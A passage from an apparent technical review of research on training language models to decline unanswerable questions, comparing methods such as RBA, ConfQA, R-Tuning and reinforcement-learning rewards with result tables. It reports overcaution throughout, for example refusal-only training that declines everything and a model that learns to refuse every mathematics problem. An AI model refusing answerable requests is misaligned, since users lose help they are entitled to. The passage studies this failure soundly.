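| Mixed data, then RESET | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Mixing the data recovered most of the lost instruction following with almost no loss of faithfulness. RESET recovered a little more. Its gain in faithfulness may be inflated, because the measures used to choose the training answers were also used to grade the final model, although the model did improve on data sets it hadn't trained on. (The score of 0.10 for the original Vicuna reflects a strict test that requires an exact extract from the passage, so it doesn't mean that the other 90% of answers were invented.)

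Later studies don't settle whether newer training methods avoid the loss. The CINGS researchers report no harm to general ability, with an average of 68.4% on eight benchmarks compared with 68.2% for standard tuning. But those benchmarks test things like school science and choosing a sensible ending to a sentence, and a model could do well on them while ignoring a request for a polite email in three paragraphs. *Finetune-RAG*'s high helpfulness ratings were for answers to passage-based questions. Its full-sentence targets and short training run may have done less damage than the data that harmed Vicuna, but testing this would require giving the model ordinary requests without passages before and after fine-tuning.

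## Training a model to decline when the passages lack the answer

When a search system fails to find the passage a question needs, the model should say that the information is missing. Many training sets for grounded answering contain no examples of this. The CINGS researchers kept only examples with a relevant passage, and every *Finetune-RAG* example has a genuine excerpt to answer from. Several teams have added refusals to the training set and ended up with models that still guess, or that refuse questions they could have answered. The outcome depends largely on which passages accompany the refusals and what else the training set contains.

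### Three versions of each question

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, train a model on three versions of every question. They call the method Regime Boundary Alignment (RBA). For the question "When did the Harlow Bridge open?", the versions might look like this:

| Passages supplied | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Support: the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 | 1932 |
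| Support plus a distractor: the Harlow Road Bridge opened in 1935 | 1932 |
| The distractor alone | Insufficient information. |

The version with both passages teaches the model to keep answering when a similar-looking passage gives a different date. Without this version, the model could learn to refuse whenever passages seem to disagree.

The loss for one question adds up the three targets:

L = ℓ(answer | support) + ℓ(answer | support and distractor) + 0.5 · ℓ(refusal | distractor)

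Each ℓ is the usual SFT loss for that target.

Without the refusal term, the loss depends only on what the model does when it has support. Suppose two models both give "1932" a probability of 0.9 when the supporting passage is present. Given only the distractor, one model gives the refusal a probability of 0.95, while the other gives it 0.02 and will probably reply "1935". If the training set has only answers as targets, both models have a loss of 0.21, so training can't favour the one that refuses. With the refusal term, the model that refuses has a loss of 0.24 and the other has a loss of 2.17. Under answer-only training, what a model does without support therefore depends on other influences, such as its earlier habits and the fact that every training example ends in an answer.

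A low loss also guarantees that the model prefers the right response on the training examples. If it assigns the wrong response at least as much probability as the right one, the right one has a probability of at most 0.5 and adds at least 0.69 to the loss, or 0.35 if it is the half-weighted refusal. So if a question's total loss is below 0.35, the model prefers the right response in all three versions. This guarantee doesn't cover new questions or other ways in which evidence can be missing.

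### Results when the search finds nothing useful

Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 2,147 questions and tested it on 863 others. Questions in three of the four test sets require combining facts from several passages, while most in the fourth, TriviaQA, require only a single fact. The model saw each test question twice, once with its supporting passages and once with related passages that lacked the answer, which were found by keyword search. The table shows averages across the four test sets.

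| Training of Qwen3 8B | Correct, with support | Answered, without support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 100% |
| None, but with an instruction to abstain | 30.06% | 33.15% |
| Answers only | 66.13% | 100% |
| Refusals only | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, plus refusals with unrelated passages | 65.62% | 66.58% |
| RBA | 66.13% | 0% |

RBA removed every unsupported answer with almost no loss of correct ones. RBA and answer-only training had the same median score over three training runs, 66.13%, but this is a coincidence. On average RBA scored 0.58 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.84 points lower to 0.67 higher. The paper's abstract reports a gain in accuracy on TriviaQA, but its table shows a drop from 55.5% to 54.3%. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both answered every unsupported question after answer-only training and none after RBA, and their accuracy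 changed by less than 0.2 points.

The distractor matters because a model can recognize an unrelated passage by its topic alone, without checking whether it contains the answer. To compare, the researchers also trained a model with each refusal attached to a passage from some other question. When the test passages were on topic, this model still answered two-thirds of the questions, including 99.2% of those from TriviaQA. Instructing the untrained model to abstain also failed on TriviaQA, where it answered 99.6% of unsupported questions, compared with 7–17% on the other sets. The model is most likely to have memorized the answers to TriviaQA's questions, so it is probably most prone to answer those without support.

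Training only on refusals produced a model that declined every question. Its unsupported-answer rate was therefore zero, and its abstention F1 was 0.67, the score any model gets by always declining when half the test questions are unanswerable.

The figures for the untrained model are harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from minor formatting, and a program identified refusals using fixed wording rules. An untrained model that replies in full sentences would fail the first test even when right, and it might refuse in wording that the rules didn't cover. The 2.85% is therefore a poor estimate of Qwen3 8B's reading comprehension, and part of the rise to 66% must come from learning the expected format. The comparison between RBA and answer-only training doesn't have this problem, because both models learned to give short answers.

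### Missing evidence that the trained model does not notice

The same RBA model did well on passages from a different search engine, which compares texts by meaning instead of keywords. It answered only 0.1% of questions when those passages lacked the answer. But it did very badly when the passages contained only part of the evidence.

Suppose a user asks when the engineer of the Harlow Bridge was born. The model needs one passage that names the engineer and another that gives the engineer's date of birth. If it has only the first, it should decline. Li, Guo and colleagues tested the RBA model on 256 such examples from each of the three multi-passage data sets, and it answered 83.07% of them instead of declining.

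A further 1,239 controlled examples tested whether the model could recognise insufficient evidence from the meaning of the text. The model answered 97.62% of those in the "seen" group, 76.50% of those with unseen templates and 99.30% of those that relied on negation, compared with 100% in every group after answer-only training. The figure for unseen templates ranged from 66% to 95% across the three training runs, so even that modest improvement is unreliable.

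These failures are as important as the 0% on complete search failures, because they suggest that the model learned something simpler than judging whether evidence is sufficient. Most of the results would fit a rule of answering whenever any passage looks like real support. In the training set, every example with a supporting passage had all the support it needed, and every example that called for a refusal had only distractors, so the model never had to check whether a chain of facts was complete. One remedy could be to add a fourth version of each question, with part of the support removed and a refusal as the target. Li, Guo and colleagues leave this problem open, so it is unknown whether that would work or would make the model refuse too often.

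### Refusal examples that did not teach refusal

An earlier experiment, in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), had much worse results. The paper calls a context sufficient if it has enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. The test doesn't require the correct answer, so a model can apply it to new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

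In each run, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on 2,000 examples from either HotpotQA or MuSiQue, a similar dataset. They tried three versions of the target answers. The first kept all the original answers, the second replaced a random 20% with "I don't know", and the third replaced the same number, but only where the context was insufficient. Each result below gives the shares of correct, declined and wrong answers.

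| Training of Mistral 7B | MuSiQue: correct / declined / wrong | HotpotQA: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4% | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2% |
| Original answers | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6% | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6% |
| 20% refusals, at random | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8% | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6% |
| 20% refusals, insufficient context | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8% | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8% |

All three versions declined less often than the untrained model, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that fine-tuning can raise abstention. Training on refusals had some effect, since the model trained on original answers never declined, but the effect was tiny.

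The mix of targets probably explains much of this. About 44% of the HotpotQA examples had sufficient context, so roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 did not. Joren and colleagues changed the target to "I don't know" in 400 of those. The remaining 720 or so still had an answer as the target, so nearly twice as many examples taught the model to answer without support as taught it to decline. RBA does not train the model on such contradictory targets. The researchers also chose between the checkpoints from one and two passes through the data by comparing their shares of correct answers, which tends to favour a model that guesses.

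Their evaluation also shows that refusing whenever the context is insufficient can discard many correct answers. Large models of the time, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, answered 35–62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. Some questions needed only a yes or no, and for others the passages supplied one of the facts needed and the model knew the rest. Joren and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the main model unchanged and using a small separate model to decide when to withhold its answer, based on both the sufficiency label and the main model's stated confidence. This raised accuracy among the answered questions by up to 10%, though for Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue it did no better than using confidence alone. The developer can also adjust the threshold for withholding answers without retraining.

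### When later training undoes the refusals

The order of training also matters. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) starts with ambiguous questions, where each reading has its own passage. For example, one passage covers the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 and another covers its theoretical explanation in 1905. Pairing a question about one event with the passage about the other makes the question unanswerable, but the passage is easily mistaken for one that answers it.

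Training models on 3,320 examples to label the passage "Sufficient" or "Insufficient" made them decline more but answer fewer questions correctly. Further training, meant to restore the lost answers, took two forms. One was ordinary question answering on 300 HotpotQA examples. The other used the same number of examples but added instructions that changed the answer, such as a length limit, and had GPT-4 check its own responses against all the instructions before the smaller model learned from them. The table gives the share of answerable questions that each model got right, followed by the share of unanswerable ones that it declined.

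| Training | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 / 58.3% | 85.1 / 63.0% | 86.1 / 74.1% |
| Sufficiency labels | 52.4 / 84.4% | 77.5 / 75.8% | 76.1 / 86.2% |
| Labels, then ordinary questions | 77.0 / 20.9% | 87.1 / 52.4% | 91.3 / 20.8% |
| Labels, then added instructions | 79.7 / 93.0% | 87.3 / 75.3% | 87.6 / 81.2% |

Training on just 300 ordinary examples made all three models worse at declining, though they kept some ability to recognise missing evidence. When Llama 2 had to add a label after its answer, it marked 66.7% of the unanswerable questions as insufficient, up from 29.5% before training, but it declined only 20.9% of them when it had to choose between answering and refusing.

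Li, Tang and Yang think the ordinary examples taught the models to ignore the instruction to decline, because that instruction never changed the right answer. That would also explain why varied instructions helped. But GPT-4 wrote the answers in the successful version, while the ordinary version used standard answers, so better training answers may explain some of the difference. The models are also old, and the refusal training and test examples came from the same data set. Still, the result is a good reason to keep refusals in every later stage of training, or to mix them with answerable questions as RBA does.

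### Whether the model may answer from memory

RBA treats a true answer as an error if the passages don't support it. That makes sense for a company's internal documents or a legal database, where users need to trace each claim to a source. Developers of a general assistant may prefer a model that answers from memory when the search fails, and they would consider many of RBA's refusals over-refusals.

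Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, take the more permissive view and count it as an error when a model declines a question it can answer without passages, whatever the search returns. They first tested which questions Qwen 2.5 7B could answer this way. Before any refusal training, the model declined 35.5% of those questions when given ten irrelevant passages.

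They then compared R-tuning, which trains a model to refuse questions it gets wrong without passages, with several forms of in-context fine-tuning, which puts passages in the training prompts. A good response in the table is either a correct answer or a refusal of a question the model couldn't answer. The last column is the share of questions the model answered correctly when one of the ten passages was relevant, calculated from the reported precision and refusal rates.

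| Training of Qwen 2.5 7B | Ten irrelevant passages: good responses | Ten irrelevant passages: known questions declined | One relevant passage in ten: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 35.5% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 45.7% | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| Irrelevant passages, answers and refusals | 62.0% | 27.0% | 64.3% |
| Relevant passages, answers only | 40.0% | 0% | 82.7% |
| Both kinds of passage, answers and refusals | 46.0% | 2.0% | 82.7% |

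R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. Training with irrelevant passages produced the best responses when the search failed, but lowered the rate of correct answers by 22 points when it succeeded. The model had learned to decline questions it couldn't answer from memory, and sometimes did so even when the passages contained the answer. Training on answers alone again produced a model that never declined.

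Like RBA, the training set in the last row combined answers with refusals, yet the model declined only 6% of questions when every passage was irrelevant. This may be because it had to learn a harder distinction. In RBA, the model can tell from the prompt whether to refuse, because the supporting passage is either present or absent. In Zhou and colleagues' training set, the model has to answer one question and refuse another when given the same ten irrelevant passages, depending on what it remembers. A smaller share of their examples are also refusals.

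Divide-Then-Align, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the same problem with preference training. It sorts questions into four groups by whether the model can answer them from memory and whether the passages contain the answer, then uses DPO with preferred responses chosen for each group. A refusal is preferred only when the model can't answer from memory and the passages lack the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues tested a version of this method, which got 33.74% of supported questions right and answered every unsupported one. This is weak evidence against Divide-Then-Align, since it comes from the developers of a competing method and the test penalises answers from memory that Divide-Then-Align allows. But the model probably couldn't answer all the unsupported questions from memory, so it should have declined at least some of them.

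### Instructions without training

A developer can also just tell a model to decline. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose supporting passages he had removed.

He then replaced the correct answer in a supporting passage with a plausible wrong one and placed that passage among four irrelevant ones. For example, the altered passage might give 1928 as the year the Harlow Bridge opened. Under the benchmark's rules, the model should decline these questions, but the models answered 41.6% of them on average, even with the instruction. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error. The table compares the five approaches he tried.

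| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with full support |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Asking the model to reason first hardly helped, because the misleading passage contains enough information for an answer, but that information is wrong. Only the two checks against the model's memory made a large difference, and both lost many good answers. They also fail if the model's memory contains the same wrong answer as the passage.

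Answering from a single fluent, false passage is only partly a failure to abstain, because grounded answering means following the passage. It isn't clear that RBA would do better. Its definition of support requires the passage to be correct, but the model receives only the text, and none of the reported tests isolates this case.

The near-perfect result on missing evidence is surprising, given that Qwen3 8B still answered 99.6% of unsupported TriviaQA questions when it had an instruction. One likely reason is that Setiawan required every response to fill in a decision field with "answer" or "abstain", which made declining an explicit option. Even without an instruction to abstain, his models answered less than 4% of questions with missing evidence in five of six combinations of model and data set. Developers can try such a format before training a model. However, adding the instruction lowered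 the share of fully supported questions answered by 12 points, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

### Questions that the passages partly cover

Real questions often have several parts. If a user asks when the Harlow Bridge opened and what it cost, and the passage gives only the date, the best reply is "It opened in 1932. The passage doesn't give the cost." Training only on complete answers and one fixed refusal gives the model no example of such a partial answer. Scoring can also hide the problem. Joren and colleagues would label the passage insufficient, but the question would count as answerable under TRUST-SCORE because the passage supports at least one claim.

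The model can answer one part of these questions and decline the other. In the partial-evidence questions that RBA failed on, a missing link made the whole answer impossible.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote three-part questions on subjects like visa rules and university admissions, supplied material for one, two or all of the parts, and scored each part separately. Some of the material could lead a model to a false inference. In one case, it said that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care, but it didn't say what the surcharge paid for. A model might wrongly conclude from this that care is free.

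Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. After Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and say which parts it didn't cover, these rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations. For example, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with an unqualified "no". With Haiku as the judge, Haiku's own answers added unsupported claims to 2% of covered parts and Llama's to 8%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the rates for the same answers were 17% and 19%. Mohammadi found these cases hard to label and changed some of his own verdicts on rereading.

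This was a pilot with 30 cases, two models and one human labeller, and it involved no fine-tuning. The results suggest that training replies should answer some parts of a question and decline others, and that whoever checks the target answers should look for lost qualifiers like "many" or "most" as well as invented facts.

### Admitting ignorance or denying the premise

A model can avoid inventing an answer and still make an unsupported claim. If a user asks what the Harlow Bridge's third deck cost, the model could reply that the passage doesn't mention a third deck, or that the bridge doesn't have one. The passage supports only the first reply, because a third deck may have been added since the passage was written.

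Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, test this distinction with questions about the video game Minecraft. Their search system covers the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and 300 of their 1,000 questions concern features from pages created later. One question is how much protection copper horse armour gives. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages list only other materials. Qwen3 32B said that the item didn't exist and gave no protection, then offered the figure for golden armour. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B invented a number. Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention. Models may answer from memory here, unlike in RBA, so the researchers also checked whether the models might have learned about the new features in training.

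The researchers tested 27 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step thinking. On average, the models acknowledged their ignorance on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search for five passages. The increase was statistically significant in 38 of 40 configurations. They report that the finding holds if denials also count as abstentions, so retrieval must have replaced some invented answers and not just turned denials into admissions of ignorance.

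Without retrieval, thinking significantly lowered the rate at which models admitted ignorance in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. Models that stopped admitting ignorance most often gave denials instead, so a test that counts denials as abstentions would miss much of this effect. With retrieval, the effect of thinking varied by model.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. But their questions all had answers, and the retrieved text often contained them, so many of the refusals that retrieval eliminated would have been unnecessary. DECLINECRAFT measures abstention only on questions that the available sources can't answer.

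The models admitted less often that the answer was missing when they could request up to two more rounds of retrieval. The rate fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search. After further searches, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes, which is the sort of distractor that RBA trains models to resist. The experiment can't separate the effect of having more passages from that of the extra searches or the prompt that triggered them.

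Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other teams had fine-tuned to abstain, two of them with Trust-Align. The smaller Trust-Align model declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the Qwen 2.5 3B model it was fine-tuned from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Failed searches can't explain most of those refusals, since the search returned the target passage for 91% of answerable questions.

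All three models became more cautious but gave fewer correct answers, and none balanced the two clearly better than the best models without such training. RBA did much better on its own test sets, with no unsupported answers and almost no loss of accuracy. Nobody has yet tested an RBA model on DECLINECRAFT, where the questions are set in short stories about a player and the retrieved passages often match the story but lack the fact needed to answer.

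## Training a model to decline when it has no passages and does not know

When a prompt has no passages, the right response depends on what that particular model can recall. The wording of the question doesn't show this, since a question about a famous bridge and one about an obscure bridge can differ only in the name. Developers therefore usually test what the model can recall before they write its training answers.

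### Sorting questions by what the model gets right

The common recipe goes back to *R-Tuning* (2023). A developer takes questions with reference answers and asks the model each one before fine-tuning. The training target is the reference answer if the model gets the question right, and an expression of uncertainty if it gets it wrong. For example, a model might know the capital of Australia but name the wrong county for a small town. Its targets would then be "Canberra" and "I don't know". The developer then fine-tunes the model on both kinds of example with ordinary SFT.

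The R-Tuning experiments used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. After training, the models were more accurate on the questions they answered than models trained to answer everything, and the advantage grew with model size. However, this measure does not account for questions the models declined but could have answered correctly.

The recipe also implies a confidence threshold. Take a group of questions that look equally hard to the model and that it answers correctly with probability p. A share p of them will have an answer as the target, and the rest will have a refusal, so SFT pushes the model towards refusing with probability 1 − p. If the model always gives its most likely response, it should answer when p is above 0.5. Stricter labelling raises the threshold. If a question counts as known only when the model gets it right in at least four of five independent attempts, the share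 with an answer as the target is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which reaches 0.5 when p is about 0.69. Real models won't follow these thresholds exactly, but the choice of labelling rule affects how cautious they become.

A single attempt per question also produces noisy labels. The model may guess correctly, or it may know the answer and give it in a form that the checker rejects. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that such errors cause both over-refusal and remaining hallucinations. They train a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal state x whether it will answer correctly. A question's distance from the classifier's boundary is

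d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the classifier's learned weights and offset. They keep only the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary, and the classifier's prediction decides whether the target is an answer or "I don't know".

On TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions, this filtering raised a combined score for answering and abstaining from R-Tuning's 74.4 to 77.1 with Llama 3 8B, and from 75.0 to 77.6 with Qwen3 8B. R-Tuning beat a plain instruction to abstain by 12 points on TriviaQA with Qwen3 8B, but the two were within 2 points of each other on all three test sets from other sources. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been specific to TriviaQA.

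### What ConfQA gains and loses

*ConfQA* (2025), by researchers at Meta, reports that a version of this recipe reduces hallucinations, meaning factually wrong answers, from 20–40% of questions to under 5%. The researchers generated questions from DBpedia, a database of facts about people, places and works, had Llama 3.1 70B answer them, and used the larger Llama 3.1 405B to check the answers. The training target was the reference answer if the 70B model had been right and "I am unsure about the answer" if it had been wrong. They added the instruction "Answer only if you are confident" to the training prompts and trained for one pass on 3,000 examples.

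The table gives the shares of correct, declined and wrong answers. SimpleQA has difficult questions about small details, and CRAG mixes simple questions with ones that require reasoning.

| Model | DBpedia: correct / declined / wrong | SimpleQA: correct / declined / wrong | CRAG: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0 / 22.0 / 26.0% | 20.0 / 44.1 / 35.9% | 58.7 / 15.6 / 25.7% |
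| Llama 3.1 70B, with the instruction | 47.0 / 26.8 / 26.2% | 16.8 / 48.0 / 35.2% | 57.5 / 22.3 / 20.2% |
| ConfQA, without the instruction | 49.9 / 33.5 / 17.5% | 17.3 / 55.8 / 26.8% | 57.0 / 19.6 / 23.4% |
| ConfQA, with the instruction | 31.5 / 63.3 / 5.2% | 4.9 / 93.1 / 2.1% | 39.4 / 56.2 / 4.4% |
| R-Tuning on DBpedia | 24.5 / 67.8 / 7.7% | 3.7 / 83.3 / 13.0% | 31.6 / 55.0 / 13.4% |
| IDK on DBpedia | 17.0 / 81.5 / 1.5% | 0.6 / 99.1 / 0.2% | 20.7 / 78.2 / 1.1% |

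Wrong answers did drop, although the DBpedia figure is 5.2%, not quite under 5%. But with the instruction, ConfQA also lost 39% of the original model's correct answers on DBpedia, 33% on CRAG and 75% on SimpleQA, where it declined 93% of the questions.

ConfQA declined selectively. On DBpedia, it answered 31.5% of questions correctly and 5.2% wrongly. If the original model had randomly withheld enough answers to match ConfQA's coverage, it would have answered about 24.5% correctly and 12.2% wrongly. Whether the drop in wrong answers justifies the loss of correct ones depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer cancels out a correct one, as in the Omniscience Index, the DBpedia score barely changes, from 26.0 to 26.3. The CRAG score rises from 33.0 to 35.0, but the original model scores about 37 with the instruction alone. If a wrong answer subtracts three points, ConfQA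 scores about 16 on DBpedia and 26 on CRAG, while the original model scores below zero with or without the instruction.

IDK, an earlier method, counts a question as known only if the model answers it consistently as well as correctly. It had the fewest wrong answers and declined the most, as the threshold calculation would suggest. R-Tuning had fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than ConfQA with the instruction. In the version of R-Tuning tested here, the target for a question the model had missed was the correct answer followed by "I am unsure", and a program later removed answers marked this way. The Meta researchers suspect that these targets trained the model on facts it didn't know, which can itself cause hallucinations. When they tested that effect by using the correct answer as the target for every question, wrong answers rose to 49.2% on DBpedia and 68.4% on SimpleQA.

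Other data in the mixture can also change how often the model refuses. Adding 10,000 examples from the Tülu 3 collection lowered ConfQA's correct answers on DBpedia from 31.5% to 20.7% and raised its refusals to 76.7%. The paper calls this "fact-feeding" and suggests the new facts confused the model. But 6,000 of the added examples were instruction-following exercises, so the new facts may not be the cause. A developer who adds refusal examples to a large training set can't assume the refusal rate will stay the same.

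General ability hardly changed. ConfQA scored 82.8% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 82.7% before training, and lost 0.9 points on a harder version. The researchers left out the instruction when testing long answers. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.4% to 42.0%, but the model declined to write 12.6% of the biographies.

Over-refusal costs less if "I am unsure" triggers a search. The Meta researchers ran the fine-tuned model and a search at the same time and stopped the search if the model answered a question whose facts don't change over time. On CRAG, this system got 62.3% of questions right, compared with 61.1% when it always used the search results, and its median response time fell from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. On SimpleQA, it got 77.2% right instead of 78.1% and saved only a tenth of a second, since it needed the search for most questions. (The paper's claim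 of "potential" accuracy above 95% assumes that every search leads to a correct answer.)

### Withholding part of an answer

When a model refuses to write a whole biography because one date is doubtful, the reader also loses the facts it could have stated correctly. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) applies this training approach to parts of answers. For each prompt, it builds a training answer from fragments that the pretrained model can produce correctly, and it drops the others or replaces them with "Unsure from here".

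Suppose a model correctly gives an engraver's birthplace and teacher but the wrong year of death. The original recipe would replace the entire answer with a refusal. HALT could instead keep the two correct facts and stop, or add "Unsure from here". Without that marker, the user gets no warning that something is missing. The marker is also useful in mathematics, where the steps after a mistake are often worthless even if the steps before it are sound.

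Becker and colleagues used Recall Rewrite answers without such a marker, and their model refused to write half of the biographies. A marker within the answer gives the model another way to stop, but the model can still learn to use it too early.

### Training on terms that do not exist

Testing a model on thousands of questions takes computing time, and the resulting labels apply only to that model. Questions about invented terms avoid both problems, because no model can know what the terms mean. They are also hard for models. In *HypoTermQA* (2024), GPT-3.5 hallucinated when asked about 43.8% of the invented terms and Llama 2 70B when asked about 41.0%, compared with 5.3% and 9.2% for real terms.

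Uluoglakci and Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a training set called HypoTermInstruct. It has 11,151 questions about terms they had confirmed did not exist, with 31,487 responses that admit uncertainty. They tested it in 800 LoRA fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

The runs came in pairs with the same settings. One model in each pair trained on generic instruction data, and the other trained on the same data with some examples replaced by HypoTermInstruct ones. This is a strong design because the total amount of data stays the same and the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of learning rate. An earlier version, *HypoTermInstruct* by Uluoglakci and Temizel, had 400 runs, with 100 settings for each of two models.

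| Measure in the 400-run version | Median change |
|---|---|
| HypoTerm Score, their own test with invented terms | +1.36% to +26.46% |
| FActScore, the share of supported claims in biographies | +0.52% to +0.61% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | −0.26% to −0.31% |

Instruction following and safety also barely changed. The gain on their own test was large in some conditions, but the gain in biographies was only about half a percent. With so many paired runs, a difference this small may be reliable, but most users would not notice it.

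One likely reason for the gap is that an invented term is an unusually clear cue. The model can learn to express doubt when a name is unfamiliar without learning to judge whether it knows a particular fact about a familiar person. Most errors in a biography come from misjudging this, since the person exists and the model often knows something about them.

### Errors that come from related knowledge

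Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this difference directly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with an acceptable answer, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born in Chicago, which they call an associated hallucination. If a model knows almost nothing about Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, they call that an unassociated hallucination.

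To classify errors, the researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B got 3,506 of 12,293 facts right and 8,787 wrong, and 1,406 of those errors were associated.

They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead barely helped. The model refused 33% of new questions with associated errors and 23.5% of those with unassociated errors.

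A possible explanation comes from the model's internal states. A classifier trained on them to tell unassociated errors from correct answers scored up to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For associated errors, the best score was 0.69. According to Cheang and colleagues, the internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it does in both correct answers and associated errors.

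Associated errors are also more common for the subjects that people ask about most. They made up 1% of responses about the least-visited Wikipedia subjects and 14% of responses about the most-visited. Unassociated errors made up another 34% of responses about the most-visited subjects, so nearly a third of the errors there were of the kind that refusal training mostly missed. That share depends on how the researchers separated the two kinds, and the refusal tests used only 200 questions of each kind and an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model might distinguish them better. Still, the result is a reason to test refusal training on questions about well-known people and places, not only obscure or invented ones.

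### Rewarding the model for declining

In reinforcement learning, the rewards depend on the model's own answers, so the developer doesn't need to decide in advance which questions the model should decline. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a response whose format a program couldn't read. With these rewards, declining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of being right is below 10%.

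They trained Qwen3 4B and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B on trivia, mathematics and long-answer questions. A quarter of the mathematics questions were unanswerable. The table gives results for the version in which the model also summarized its reasoning for the judge.

| Model | TriviaQA: correct / wrong | SimpleQA: correct / wrong | Unanswerable mathematics: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 33.7 / 65.9% | 2.7 / 70.6% | 5.5% |
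| Qwen3 4B, after | 45.4 / 28.9% | 1.8 / 13.0% | 74.2% |
| MiMo 7B, before | 36.5 / 61.5% | 1.9 / 51.1% | 40.6% |
| MiMo 7B, after | 45.9 / 27.9% | 2.2 / 14.2% | 84.4% |

Wrong answers on TriviaQA fell by more than half, and correct answers increased. Part of that increase may come from learning the expected format, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. The training questions also came from TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, which wasn't in the training data, both models cut wrong answers by more than 70% with hardly any change in the number of correct ones. However, they had answered few SimpleQA questions correctly before training.

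With ConfQA, by contrast, the model gave fewer correct answers on every test. This suggests that reinforcement learning may be better than SFT but doesn't establish it, because the models, questions and instructions all differed. Reinforcement learning may have an advantage because it rewards better answers as well as refusals, and because the reward is based on what the model can do at that moment, while SFT labels record what it could do before training began. Wang and colleagues found that MiMo's wrong answers fell quickly in the first 40 of 140 training steps, while most of the gain in correct answers came later.

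After training, long answers contained fewer correct claims, a loss that short-answer tests don't measure. On LongFact, which asks for detailed factual answers, the share of Qwen3 4B's claims that were correct rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7, so an average answer contained about 14 correct claims instead of 20. The model also learned to refuse about 30% of requests for biographies. When the researchers rewarded answers for having more claims, the answers got longer but less accurate.

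### When the reward leads to refusing everything

The constant caution that Arora and colleagues saw on a maze task also occurred in mathematics. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, Qwen3 1.7B came to decline every mathematics problem in its training set, even though correct answers still earned a higher reward.

Suppose the model has a probability of 0.01 of being right, 0.98 of declining and 0.01 of being wrong. The standard objective is the average reward,

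J = P(correct) + c · P(declined)

where c is the reward for declining. In a simple model with one score for each outcome, the gradient on the score for a correct answer is P(correct) · (1 − J). With c at 0.4, J is 0.402 and the gradient is only 0.006. Once the model almost always declines, it has very little pressure to try again.

Arora and colleagues therefore maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) · log P(correct) + c · log(1 − P(wrong))

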